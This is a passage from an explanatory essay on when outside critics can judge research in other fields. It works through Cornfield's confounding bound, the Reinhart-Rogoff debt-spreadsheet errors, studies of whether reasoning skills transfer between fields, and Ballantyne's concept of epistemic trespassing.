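Suppose 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers carry the gene. If it multiplies the risk by 10, smokers will have about 2.9 times the risk of non-smokers. If it multiplies the risk by 100, they will have about 3.9 times the risk. However dangerous the gene is, the ratio of the two groups' risks never reaches 4, because the gene is only four times as common among smokers. In general, the ratio of risks stays below the ratio of the gene's frequencies in the two groups. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

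The gene would also have to multiply the risk by at least nine. Even if every smoker carried it and no non-smoker did, smokers' risk would be only k times as high. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines the two conditions. If the gene is a times as common among smokers, the highest ratio it can produce is:

(a × k) / (a + k − 1)

When a and k are both 9, this comes to only 4.8. They would both have to be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold risk.

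People still misstate this condition. *The impossible confounder* (2025), an analysis of COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that a × k be at least as large as the observed ratio. By that rule, a cause three times as common in one group that tripled the risk could explain a ninefold difference. Under the correct formula, it could explain at most a 1.8-fold difference. The mistake overstates how much a hidden cause can explain, so correcting it would strengthen an argument that no such cause could account for the vaccines' apparent benefit.

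### What the bound needed from medicine

Cornfield's mathematics does not rule out a gene that is nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Judging whether such a gene, or another trait with the same pattern, is likely to exist takes knowledge of how the two groups differ.

*Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) uses a 1958 study in which smokers had 10.7 times the risk of dying of lung cancer but only 1.7 times the risk of dying of coronary heart disease. Another study, by Cornfield's co-author Abraham Lilienfeld, found that bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. Bad temper could not explain the figure for lung cancer, since 2.6 is far below 10.7. But it might explain the figure for heart disease if bad temper at least tripled the risk of dying of that disease. Judging whether it does requires knowledge of heart disease and can't be done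 with a formula alone.

A critic must also decide which ratio to use. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how a US government committee weighed the evidence in 1964. Seven studies that followed people over time gave an average ratio of 10.8, but individual results ranged from 4.9 to 20.2. The committee rejected two other studies, by a tobacco company, that found no extra deaths. These studies compared tobacco workers with the general population and did not record which workers smoked. People with jobs tend to be healthier than the general population, which could have hidden the harm.

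The bound does not address Fisher's other suggestion, that early cancer makes people smoke. Judging that suggestion requires knowing when people start smoking and how long lung cancer takes to develop. Smokers usually start decades before a diagnosis, so the cancer would have to influence their behaviour long before anyone could detect it.

Researchers eventually tested the idea of a common genetic cause more directly, by studying twins and measuring people's genes. They found that genetic differences contributed too little to lung cancer to explain its association with smoking.

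## What a proven flaw says about the conclusion

Fisher was right that the early figures on smoking allowed other explanations, but smoking does cause lung cancer. A critic can be right that a study is flawed and still be wrong to reject its conclusion, because one study is rarely the only evidence. Anyone who discards a flawed study should believe what the remaining evidence supports, but an outsider who can prove the flaw may not know that evidence.

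### Two fields that drop the same study

Suppose two teams run trials with the same design, one testing whether a high-fibre breakfast makes people eat less and the other testing whether a blue breakfast bowl does. Earlier evidence makes the fibre effect 90 per cent likely and the bowl effect 5 per cent likely. Both trials have 80 per cent power, and both find an effect that is significant at the 0.05 threshold.

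Such a result has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the effect is real and a 5 per cent chance if it is not, so each field should multiply its odds by 16. The odds for fibre rise from 9:1 to 144:1, and the odds for the bowl rise from 1:19 to 16:19. Then a statistician discovers that both teams used a faulty program that shuffled people between the groups at random. This makes the results worthless, so both fields discard them.

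| Chance that the effect is real | High-fibre breakfast | Blue bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 90% | 5% |
| After the significant result | 99% | 46% |
| After discarding the trial | 90% | 5% |
| If the flaw had only weakened the trial, making the result 3 times as likely under a real effect | 96% | 14% |

The statistician proved that both trials contain the same error, yet one conclusion is still very probably true and the other very probably false. The difference comes entirely from how likely each conclusion was before the trial, given what was known about the subject, and the statistician may not know that.

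Discarding a trial also gives a field no reason to be less confident than it was before the trial. To argue that fibre is less than 90 per cent likely to work, the statistician would need evidence against it, such as a corrected analysis in which the fibre group ate more.

### The statistician's fallacy

Chris Hallquist's post *The Statistician's Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, is named after the belief that a mistake in the statistics is enough to dismiss a finding. Statisticians usually know statistics better than other scientists do, so they will often find real mistakes when they examine papers closely, including many in papers whose conclusions are correct. A mistake is therefore only weak evidence that a conclusion is false.

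Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic finds a mistake in 50 per cent of papers with true conclusions and 60 per cent of papers with false ones. If a conclusion was 90 per cent likely to be true, finding a mistake in the paper lowers that to about 88 per cent. This applies when nobody has worked out how the mistake affected the result. If correcting it reverses the result, the paper becomes evidence against its original conclusion.

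Hallquist's example was a philosophy professor who knew statistics well and believed that mobile phones cause cancer. She looked for flaws in studies that conflicted with her views, and often found real ones. But a critic who checks only unwelcome studies will find mistakes only in those, even if the welcome ones contain just as many. One commenter saw the same pattern among supporters of September 11 conspiracy theories, who search very long official reports for errors and always find some.

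Hallquist admits to generalising from about three cases, so the post can't show how common the fallacy is among statisticians. Hallquist also makes an exception for new findings that experts have not yet made up their minds about, where bad statistics may be reason enough to set the finding aside. The blue bowl would be such a case. When a solid majority of experts agree, Hallquist thinks an outsider should assume the evidence as a whole supports them.

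### When an error should count for more

Another commenter objected that if scientists need statistics to reach the truth, undermining their statistics matters a great deal. Hallquist says that essentially all sciences rely heavily on statistics, so the many grounds for an expert consensus may all be statistical studies by people who learned the same bad habits.

How much a proven flaw matters to a conclusion supported by several studies depends on whether the studies could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies support a conclusion, and each has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes it worthless. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are worthless is about 1 in 1,000. If the possible flaw is in an instrument that all ten depend on, the chance is 50 per cent. Diet questionnaires were such an instrument in obesity research.

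A commenter on Hallquist's post gives the example of psychology studies whose participants all came from rich, educated Western societies. This shared flaw could undermine every study at once, but a critic who rejects the conclusion for this reason has to think it plausible that the effect exists only in those societies. Judging that takes knowledge of the subject, as with the office workers in the breakfast study.

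An error may also be a sign of careless work. Suppose one team in five is careless, and that careless teams leave a visible error in 80 per cent of their papers while careful teams leave one in 40 per cent. Finding an error then raises the chance that the team is careless from 20 to 33 per cent. One error is weak evidence of carelessness, but about 150 inconsistencies in four articles, as in the buffet studies, are much stronger evidence. Even then, the critic has reason to distrust all of that team's work, but not what other people have found.

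Gelman said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his own papers contain lots of mistakes or poor analyses. If mistakes are this common, finding one in a paper is only weak evidence that its conclusion is wrong. Gelman also warned against presuming that a paper is correct because nobody can find exactly what is wrong with it.

### Whether the criticism would change a decision

In *How Should We Critique Research?*, Gwern Branwen proposes ranking the importance of each criticism by "the probability that it would change a hypothetical decision based on that research."

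In the breakfast example, suppose a canteen manager will serve high-fibre breakfasts if they are at least 80 per cent likely to work, and buy blue bowls, which are cheap, if they are at least 30 per cent likely to work. Discarding the fibre trial lowers the probability from 99 to 90 per cent, so the manager still serves the breakfasts. Discarding the bowl trial lowers it from 46 to 5 per cent, so the manager doesn't buy the bowls. Both trials have the same flaw, but by Branwen's criterion it matters only in the bowl trial, where it changes the manager's decision.

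The criterion can also give different results for a paper's main conclusion and for its practical use. The black-plastic error, for example, mattered mainly to people deciding whether to keep their spatulas.

Applying the criterion takes a good deal of knowledge, because a critic has to know what can influence the outcome being measured. Branwen thinks that a lack of blinding (letting people know which treatment they received) can ruin a study of a small gain in IQ scores, because people who expect to improve may try harder on the test. It matters much less in a trial that counts deaths from cancer, because patients' optimism does not affect whether they survive.

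Some of the necessary knowledge is about research in general. Branwen argues that invented data improve no decision in any field. Mistaking a correlation for a cause is nearly as serious. If only a quarter of such correlations are causal, someone who assumed they all were should cut the expected benefit of acting on one by 75 per cent. But a slightly wrong probability distribution rarely changes a decision, unless the decision depends on extreme cases, such as the worst flood in a century. An outsider who has seen many studies fail can learn rules like these, but the exceptions depend on the subject.

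Branwen concedes that nobody can simply tell a reader how important each flaw is, and that it is often unclear which decisions depend on a study. The criterion is most useful as a question for critics, who should be able to say which decision would change and why.

### Reinhart and Rogoff on public debt

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, which compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. They measured debt as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. They reported that in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, growth averaged about 3 to 4 per cent a year when debt was below 90 per cent of GDP, and −0.1 per cent when it was above. Politicians who wanted to reduce government debt, including the US congressman Paul Ryan and Britain's finance minister, George Osborne,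 cited the paper.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figures. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), the economist Robert Pollin at first assumed that the student had to be wrong. Then Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put average growth above the 90 per cent mark at 2.2 per cent. They traced the difference to a small copying slip and three larger problems:

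- A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation omitted several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt and mostly strong growth.
- Each country counted equally, however long its debt stayed above 90 per cent. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, with growth of −7.6 per cent, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4 per cent.

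Herndon and his colleagues recalculated the average with every combination of the three:

| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth above 90 per cent debt |
|---|---|
| None (every year in every country counts equally) | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weight | 1.4% |
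| Omitted years and equal weight | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

The table shows that the formula error contributed little to the −0.1 per cent, which the World Economic Forum blamed on "a basic Excel error". From the row with all three problems, correcting the formula alone raises the average by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for restoring the omitted years alone and 1.7 for changing the weights alone. These add up to more than the whole gap of 2.2 points because the problems made each other worse. New Zealand's bad year made up a seventh of the average only because its four other high-debt years were missing and every country had equal weight.

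### Which part needed economics

Anyone with the spreadsheet could confirm the formula error. Reinhart and Rogoff conceded it at once in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* but denied that it affected their central message.

The omitted years were easy to see in the spreadsheet, but judging whether the omissions were reasonable requires knowledge of the historical sources. Reinhart and Rogoff objected strongly to the charge of selective omission, saying they had only just added New Zealand's postwar figures and had not yet checked them. In a further reply in the New York Times (2013), they pointed out that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, which had low debt and fast growth and would have strengthened their result. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, later reported a probable transcription error in the standard source for New Zealand's postwar growth.

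Herndon and colleagues also asked why the paper had kept the United States' data for 1946 to 1949, when the economy shrank in three years out of four. The economist Paul Krugman objected to the same years in *Lack Of Nuance Is Not The Problem* (2013). He called the paper's sloppiness immediately obvious, because it had blamed debt for slow American growth in the late 1940s, when the country was demobilising after a war. This critique requires knowledge of the subject but not the paper's spreadsheet, so an economist could have made it as soon as the paper came out.

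Judging the weighting took specialist knowledge. James Hamilton, an expert on the statistics of economic data, explained the choice in Econbrowser's *Reinhart-Rogoff data problems*. If every country with high debt has the same expected growth rate, each year is another observation of that rate and should count equally. If countries differ, it makes more sense to average each country's years first, so that Greece's 19 years do not outweigh America's 4. Hamilton thought that countries do differ and that the best estimate lies between the two methods. In a second post, *Reinhart-Rogoff and Herndon-Ash-Pollin*, he called it "quite unjustified" to suggest that weighting countries equally was deeply flawed.

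Pollin and Ash, in *Reply to Prof. Hamilton regarding “Reinhart-Rogoff Data Problems”*, answered that a result used to guide policy should survive any defensible method of averaging. An outsider can apply this test without deciding who is right about weights. The choice matters a great deal only when the postwar years are missing, and hardly at all with all the data included, when weighting countries equally gives 1.9 per cent and counting every year gives 2.2.

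### What was left of the conclusion

Reinhart and Rogoff replied that they had always relied more on medians, which are less sensitive to extreme years. Their published median for growth above 90 per cent debt was 1.6 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent in the group just below. But as Herndon and colleagues noted, the same formula error and omissions affected the medians. When Reinhart and Rogoff corrected the medians in May 2013, still weighting countries equally, the median above 90 per cent rose to 2.5 per cent, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 1.3 points to 0.4.

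They also argued that even a small gap in growth matters if it lasts. They wrote that a country growing 1 percentage point below trend for 23 years, the average length of a high-debt episode, would end up with output roughly 25 per cent below trend. The correct figure is about 20 per cent, since growing at 2 per cent instead of 3 for that long leaves output at about 80 per cent of trend. Any reader can prove this error, but it barely weakens their argument, because a 20 per cent loss is still enormous.

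The critique defeated the claim that growth falls sharply when public debt reaches 90 per cent of GDP. *The 90% Public Debt Threshold*, an OECD working paper, tested the same data formally and found no such threshold, though it found signs of weaker growth at quite moderate levels of debt. Rogoff says that he and Reinhart never meant a sudden change at 90 per cent, and that they compared the threshold to a speed limit in 2010.

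Whether debt slows growth at all is a different question. Anyone can see from arithmetic that slow growth can cause high debt, since a country with debt of 88 per cent of GDP will pass 90 per cent without borrowing anything if its economy shrinks by 3 per cent. Reinhart and Rogoff answered that high-debt episodes last too long for recessions to be the whole explanation, and judging that answer requires knowledge of economics.

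Rogoff complained that "one cannot pretend to overturn an entire literature without citing it". Other economists had found a link between debt and slow growth using different data, and a mistake in one spreadsheet could not refute their findings. Pollin and Ash had not claimed otherwise, and wrote that nothing in their paper implied that governments never need to worry about debt.

Economists still disagree about that literature. *Do higher public debt levels reduce economic growth?* (Heimberger, 2023) combines 816 estimates from 47 studies. On average, annual growth was 0.14 percentage points lower when debt was higher by 10 per cent of GDP, but after a correction for publication bias the data were consistent with no effect. *The Impact of Public Debt on Economic Growth* (Salmon, 2026) surveys the literature and concludes that higher debt goes with slower growth, especially above 75 to 80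 per cent of GDP. *Explaining cross-country heterogeneity in debt overhang thresholds* (Goumilevski, Guevara and colleagues) estimates a separate threshold for each of 105 countries and finds that they vary widely. To choose among these results, a reader would have to know how each paper handled unpublished studies, differences between countries and the effect of slow growth on debt.

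## Experiments on whether methodological skill carries across fields

The worked cases so far have assumed that a statistician who can compare two groups in one field can do it in any other. When someone successfully uses a skill learned in one field in another, psychologists call it *transfer*. They have often looked for transfer without finding it, which Ballantyne gives as a reason to be cautious about trespassing.

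Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, trace doubts about whether skills carry over between tasks to Edward Thorndike. In the early twentieth century, Thorndike found that practice at estimating the areas of rectangles did little to help people estimate the areas of rectangles of another size and shape. Later research tested logic with a puzzle in which four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back, people have to turn over the A and the 7. In one experiment, about 20 per cent of people solved this puzzle, while about 60 per cent solved a problem about needing permission to do something, which had the same logic. In another, a whole course in logic did not improve performance on such puzzles. A critic may therefore know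 a rule and still not notice that it applies.

### What graduate students learn

Lehman and his colleagues thought that statistical rules might transfer better than logic. They tested graduate students at the University of Michigan at the start of their first year, and two years later retested 24 of those in psychology, 87 in medicine, 77 in law and 18 in chemistry.

Many of the questions had nothing to do with research. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12 per cent under him. The most damaging reply is that crime fell by 18 per cent in the two most similar cities nearby. Another question is why the best baseball batters often average .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever averaged that over a season. The answer is that a high average so early may be luck.

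The psychology students improved greatly at such questions and the medical students substantially, but the law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. The law students got better at logic problems like the one about the cards, perhaps because lawyers constantly deal with permissions and obligations. In a separate check with 129 medical students, taking the test twice did not by itself raise scores.

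The team then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and this time split the psychologists by specialty. The scores for statistical and methodological reasoning were:

| UCLA students | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, social-science branches | 40.5% | 64.2% |
| Psychology, natural-science branches | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% |

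Only the first group's change was significant. The natural-science branches, such as physiological psychology, also teach statistics, but Lehman and colleagues suggest that their students get less practice applying it to everyday events. The second row is based on only 8 first-year and 9 third-year students, so the difference between the two kinds of psychology student may not appear in other samples.

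Thompson, Rosenblum and Koslowski (1998), in *Is Formal Training Really Formal?*, offer another explanation: students who did well on the test may have recognised familiar confounders without learning a skill that would work in, say, chemistry. Psychology courses teach the general rule "consider alternative explanations", but they also teach which alternatives are common in social science, such as volunteers who differ from everyone else.

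To separate the two, Thompson and her colleagues taught some first-year college students about a particular source of error, such as relying on volunteers or losing people who drop out. They taught others only the general rule, then asked everyone to criticise four summaries of social-science research, some flawed and some sound. In the preliminary findings, reported without numbers, students who had learned about a particular source of error were more likely to look for it. Those who had learned only the rule tried to think of alternatives, but they were less accurate and often raised problems that the study didn't have.

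This objection weakens the evidence from Michigan but does not invalidate it. A batting average that falls over a season is not one of the standard confounders of social science, and recognising the role of luck in the fall requires a general understanding of small samples. Still, nearly all of Lehman and his colleagues' examples concern human behaviour, so they do not show that a psychologist could find the confounder in a study of alloys.

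Experiments with short lessons avoid the problem that students choose their own subjects. Fong and Nisbett (1991) taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones, using examples from either sport or ability testing. People tested immediately did as well in the other domain as in the one they had studied. After two weeks, performance had not declined in the studied domain. It had declined in the other, but was still better than that of people who had had no lesson. An outsider's statistical judgement may therefore be least reliable when years have passed since the training and the new field looks nothing like the old examples.

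### Designing experiments in an unfamiliar area

Established researchers have had much more practice than students. In *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*, Schraagen (1993) asked four groups in psychology to plan a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. The groups were specialists in the senses, professors from other areas of psychology, graduate students and undergraduates.

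The professors from other areas worked in much the same way as the specialists. They made sure they understood the problem, chose a type of experiment, imagined running it and gradually filled in the details. The graduate students and undergraduates were less systematic. But other specialists rated the outside professors' plans considerably lower than the specialists' plans. The outside professors' plans were logical but would probably have failed because of practical obstacles. Schraagen concludes that experts keep the form of their reasoning in an unfamiliar area, but its content gets worse.

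Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, asked participants to explain why people remember more when they spread their study over several sessions. One theory was that memories become attached to the surroundings, which change over time, so spaced study attaches them to more surroundings. The other was that the mind adjusts how fast it forgets something to how often it encounters it. Participants chose the settings for imaginary experiments, saw realistic results supplied by a computer, and could then design new experiments.

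Schunn and Anderson tested four professors who studied memory, six professors of social or developmental psychology, and 30 undergraduates. They divided the undergraduates by their scores on a mathematics test.

| | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
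| Broke general rules for choosing settings (average rate) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory by opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Ran an experiment so easy or hard that it showed little | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| Described the effect of each factor correctly | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |

Like the memory researchers, the outside psychologists had the skills in the first three rows, and they were equally good at noticing when one factor changed the effect of another. They did worse where the task required knowledge of memory. The memory researchers more often varied the kind of memory test, because they knew that many results depend on it. They also always made the delay before the test similar to the gap between study sessions, which the outsiders often didn't do. The second theory makes its most important predictions when the two are similar. Everyone had read a description of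 that theory, so an outsider could in principle have worked this out, but doing so seems to take experience in thinking about memory.

The difference affected the conclusions. In the simulation, changing the surroundings between study sessions had no effect, so the first theory was wrong. All four memory researchers found this out, but a much smaller share of the other participants did.

Such small groups allow only rough comparisons. The 17 per cent in the fourth row is one psychologist out of six, and Schunn and Anderson had so few experts that they marked differences as notable at p-values up to 0.2. Finding no difference in general skills between the two groups of professors is therefore weak evidence that none exists, though both groups scored very highly.

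A social psychologist is also not much of an outsider to memory research. In an earlier experiment, which Schunn and Anderson describe, James Voss and colleagues tested people from more distant fields. They asked participants how they would raise crop production if they ran the Soviet agriculture ministry. Political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, whether they specialised in the Soviet Union or in other regions. Chemistry professors, much like undergraduates, went straight to a long list of concrete proposals. The chemists may have had the right skills but known too little about Soviet farming to use them.

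Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, therefore tested graduate students from two more distant fields on tasks from both. They recruited 11 graduate students in biology and 17 in industrial psychology, as well as 33 undergraduates. Everyone did a biology task, about what affects the growth of a bacterium that causes sores on fish, and a psychology task, about which managers appraise their staff objectively. In each task, they ran simulated experiments to find the effects of six factors.

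Harrison and Schunn found no significant difference on any measure between the graduate students' work inside and outside their own fields. The gradu
students explored a wider range of settings than the undergraduates and took more notes. They also changed fewer factors at once, an average of 1.23 per experiment compared with 1.42, which made their results easier to interpret.

This is the best evidence here that experimental method transfers between distant sciences, but the task gave outsiders a lot of help. The computer listed the six factors and measured the outcome perfectly, so nobody had to know what might matter or whether an instrument worked. Real studies seldom come with a complete list of causes. Harrison and Schunn also made one effect in each task the opposite of what the field would expect, and people working in their own field were no better at describing it. The task tested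 designing experiments rather than criticising them, and someone can avoid a problem in their own design without being able to recognise it in somebody else's paper.

A single course also doesn't seem to be enough to teach these skills. Schunn and Anderson, in *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, gave the memory task to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken a course in research methods and 41 who had just finished one. The second group was only modestly better, even at the most basic skills.

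### Adding a statistician to peer review

Medical journals sometimes ask statisticians to review papers alongside doctors, which gives a more realistic test of outside criticism. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a randomized trial at the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica*. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly chose which papers also went to a statistical reviewer, and which papers' clinical reviewers received a checklist of what a good report should contain.

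Cobo and colleagues tested whether adding a statistician or a checklist to peer review improved papers. Two raters, who did not know which papers a statistician had reviewed, scored 115 papers before and after review on a 36-item scale running from 36 to 180 points. Papers reviewed without a statistician improved by an average of 4.5 points if the reviewers had no checklist and 4.7 if they had one. With a statistician, the improvements were 9.1 and 11.3 points. Cobo and colleagues estimated the statistician's effect at 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.3 to 6.7, and found no significant effect of the checklist.

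The statistician significantly improved 10 of the 36 items, when chance alone would produce about two. The largest gains were in quantitative methods, clear reporting, study design and the reporting of multiple measures. The ten did not include the items on how far the findings generalise, what new knowledge they add and how they fit with other evidence. We would expect roughly this division if statisticians are good at criticism that needs little knowledge of medicine. But the trial was not designed to compare kinds of criticism, and the statistician may also have improved some items where the effect did not reach significance.

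The gain is also small, at less than 4 per cent of the scale's range, and may partly come from having three reviewers instead of two. A trial that added a third doctor would help to settle this. Of the 39 statistical reviewers, 18 had degrees in medicine, biology or psychology, so many were not outsiders. The raters scored the quality of the written report, so nobody knows whether the papers' conclusions became more accurate.

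*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with an earlier one and found that a statistician improved papers by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Both trials came from the same team and journal, so they are weak evidence about other fields.

### How many errors readers catch

An outsider's skill is useful only if it helps them notice flaws. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30 per cent. They most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to groups. More than 60 per cent of the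 reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40 per cent of the others did. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to catch errors, particularly those about a study's context.

These figures probably understate what reviewers notice, because someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. One participant in an earlier *BMJ* experiment, who wrote to Times Higher Education, had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review.

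According to ASAPbio's summary of the *BMJ* trial, trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than untrained ones, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

Readers do even worse with contradictions in tables, although spotting many of these takes only arithmetic. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 people, from medical students to professors, a published report on stem-cell treatment for heart failure. It contained 39 known contradictions and impossible figures. For example, the control group had 200 patients, so every percentage should have been a multiple of 0.5, but one was 18.1. A measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539,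 but the table gave the change as −29.3.

Although the researchers had told them to look for such problems, 62 per cent of the readers found none, and together they missed 95.3 per cent of the opportunities to spot one. Experience helped only a little, as the number of papers readers had published correlated at just 0.13 with the number of contradictions they found. Only 30 per cent described looking for contradictions in both of the first two tables, so many had not really searched. An error that anyone can verify may therefore survive for years because nobody checks the arithmetic, which is a good argument for the automated checks described earlier.

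More readers help, because different people notice different things. If every reader had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of noticing a given contradiction, a group would need 15 readers to have a better than even chance of catching it. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* describes three scientists who each read 100 trial reports. Of the 479 contradictions that the team eventually agreed on, 62 per cent had been noticed by only one of the three.

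A narrower task also seems to help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online tool identified missing information in trial reports more accurately than the journals' usual review process. In *Discrepancy review*, reviewers only compared a paper with the plan registered beforehand, and pairs mostly agreed about the substantial differences. Someone new to a field could do much of this work, though judging whether a departure from the plan was reasonable may still require a specialist.

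Cole and colleagues also showed their readers the full list of contradictions and asked whether the paper's conclusion was correct. Of those who answered, 49 per cent said no and 22 per cent said yes. Some of those who said no may have meant only that the evidence no longer supported the conclusion, but others perhaps inferred directly from the claimed errors that it was false.

Counts of detected errors don't include mistaken objections, so a reviewer who objected to everything would score perfectly on planted errors. This matters because outsiders typically err by objecting to something sound. Thompson and her colleagues included sound studies in their test, but their critics were students. None of the experiments here was a direct test, which would give specialists in the subject and methodologists from other fields the same mixture of sound and flawed papers, and count both the flaws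 they found and the false objections they made.

### Guessing which findings will replicate

Outsiders may also doubt a finding simply because it sounds implausible. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology about 27 prominent findings in social science. Other researchers had already repeated all the studies and had failed to reproduce several of the findings. The participants predicted the outcome correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they also learned how strong the original evidence was, the figure rose to 67 per cent, or about two more correct predictions out of 27.

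Both figures are useful for deciding which findings to check first, but a critic who dismissed individual studies on this basis would often be wrong, because even with the extra information, a third of the predictions failed. The improvement does suggest that people without specialist training can use a summary of statistical evidence when given one.

The first figure reflects knowledge of the subject more than skill in method. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of how people behave, which gives them a rough sense of which social science findings are plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* quotes the researchers' conclusion that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. Intuition would probably be a much worse guide to which genetic variants affect schizophrenia or how closely a new alloy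 should resemble older ones, because few people have relevant experience.

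## When an outsider may judge

In the experiment on planning a taste test, professors from other areas of psychology reasoned much as the specialists did, but their plans would probably have failed in practice. Many outside critics likewise have good general skills but too little knowledge of the subject. Ballantyne asks what such people should believe once they notice that they lack that knowledge.

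### Ballantyne's principle and three defences

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no benefit, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. Ballantyne uses Pauling as an obvious case of epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgment in a field where one lacks expertise. Ballantyne thinks less obvious cases are common because so many questions need expertise from more than one field. Finding out what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Finding out whether a high-fibre breakfast makes people eat less takes both statistics and nutrition science, so a statistician who confidently answers yes or no is trespassing.

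Ballantyne's principle applies to experts in one field who accept a claim and recognise that they lack another field's evidence about it, or the skills to evaluate that evidence. They have reason to become less confident, unless they have a *defence*, a reason to think they have not broken any rule of good reasoning. Trespassers may still be right, but only by luck. Ballantyne leaves open how much less confident they should become.

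He considers three defences:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
- The critic's own evidence is conclusive.
- The critic's own skills transfer to the other field.

Ballantyne uses the first of these to dismiss astrology. He grants that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but denies that these give them a reliable method. Usually, a critic would have to study a field closely to show that it has nothing to offer, and would then no longer be an outsider. A commenter on the LessWrong post *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty* objects that this defence convinces only people who already think the field is worthless, and asks us to imagine using it against religion or critical theory. The objection is fair, though outsiders can at least test an astrologer's predictions.

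Conclusive evidence is rare in the disputes that interest Ballantyne. He asks why researchers would still be arguing if somebody already had it, and a critic who claims to have settled a question needs to answer that.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by claiming that their skills transfer to the new field. He doubts this claim partly because they have no track record there. If a classical pianist who had never studied jazz claimed to play it like Oscar Peterson, we would want to hear a performance before believing it. A rule such as "consider alternative explanations" is also hard to follow without knowing what the alternatives might be. People also apply familiar methods where they don't belong. In one study, schoolchildren were asked the age of a captain whose ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and about three quarters calculated an answer.

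Someone whose skill transfers perfectly to another field may still not know that field's evidence. The statistician may compare the two breakfast groups flawlessly without having read any earlier trial of fibre. Ballantyne therefore requires anyone who relies on transferred skill to show that they also have enough of the evidence.

### An argument for the content-neutral critic

The statistician who objects to the snack figure is not trying to find out whether fibre works. The case for allowing such criticism has two premises:

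- Judging a question takes only the evidence and skills that the question calls for.
- Some questions about a study call only for the report and mathematics.

If both are true, an outsider who has the report and knows the mathematics can judge those questions.

The first premise fits Ballantyne's definitions, under which someone can be an expert on a question as narrow as whether a percentage is possible. Such an expert may also ignore other methods of answering the question. Ballantyne describes a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one. Similarly, anyone who has multiplied 60 by 7,000 can correct the figure in the black-plastic study without asking a toxicologist.

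Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, give a reason to doubt the first premise. They think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. This means taking the field's opinions and debates very seriously and being cautious about dissent. People usually learn how to do this through long experience in the field.

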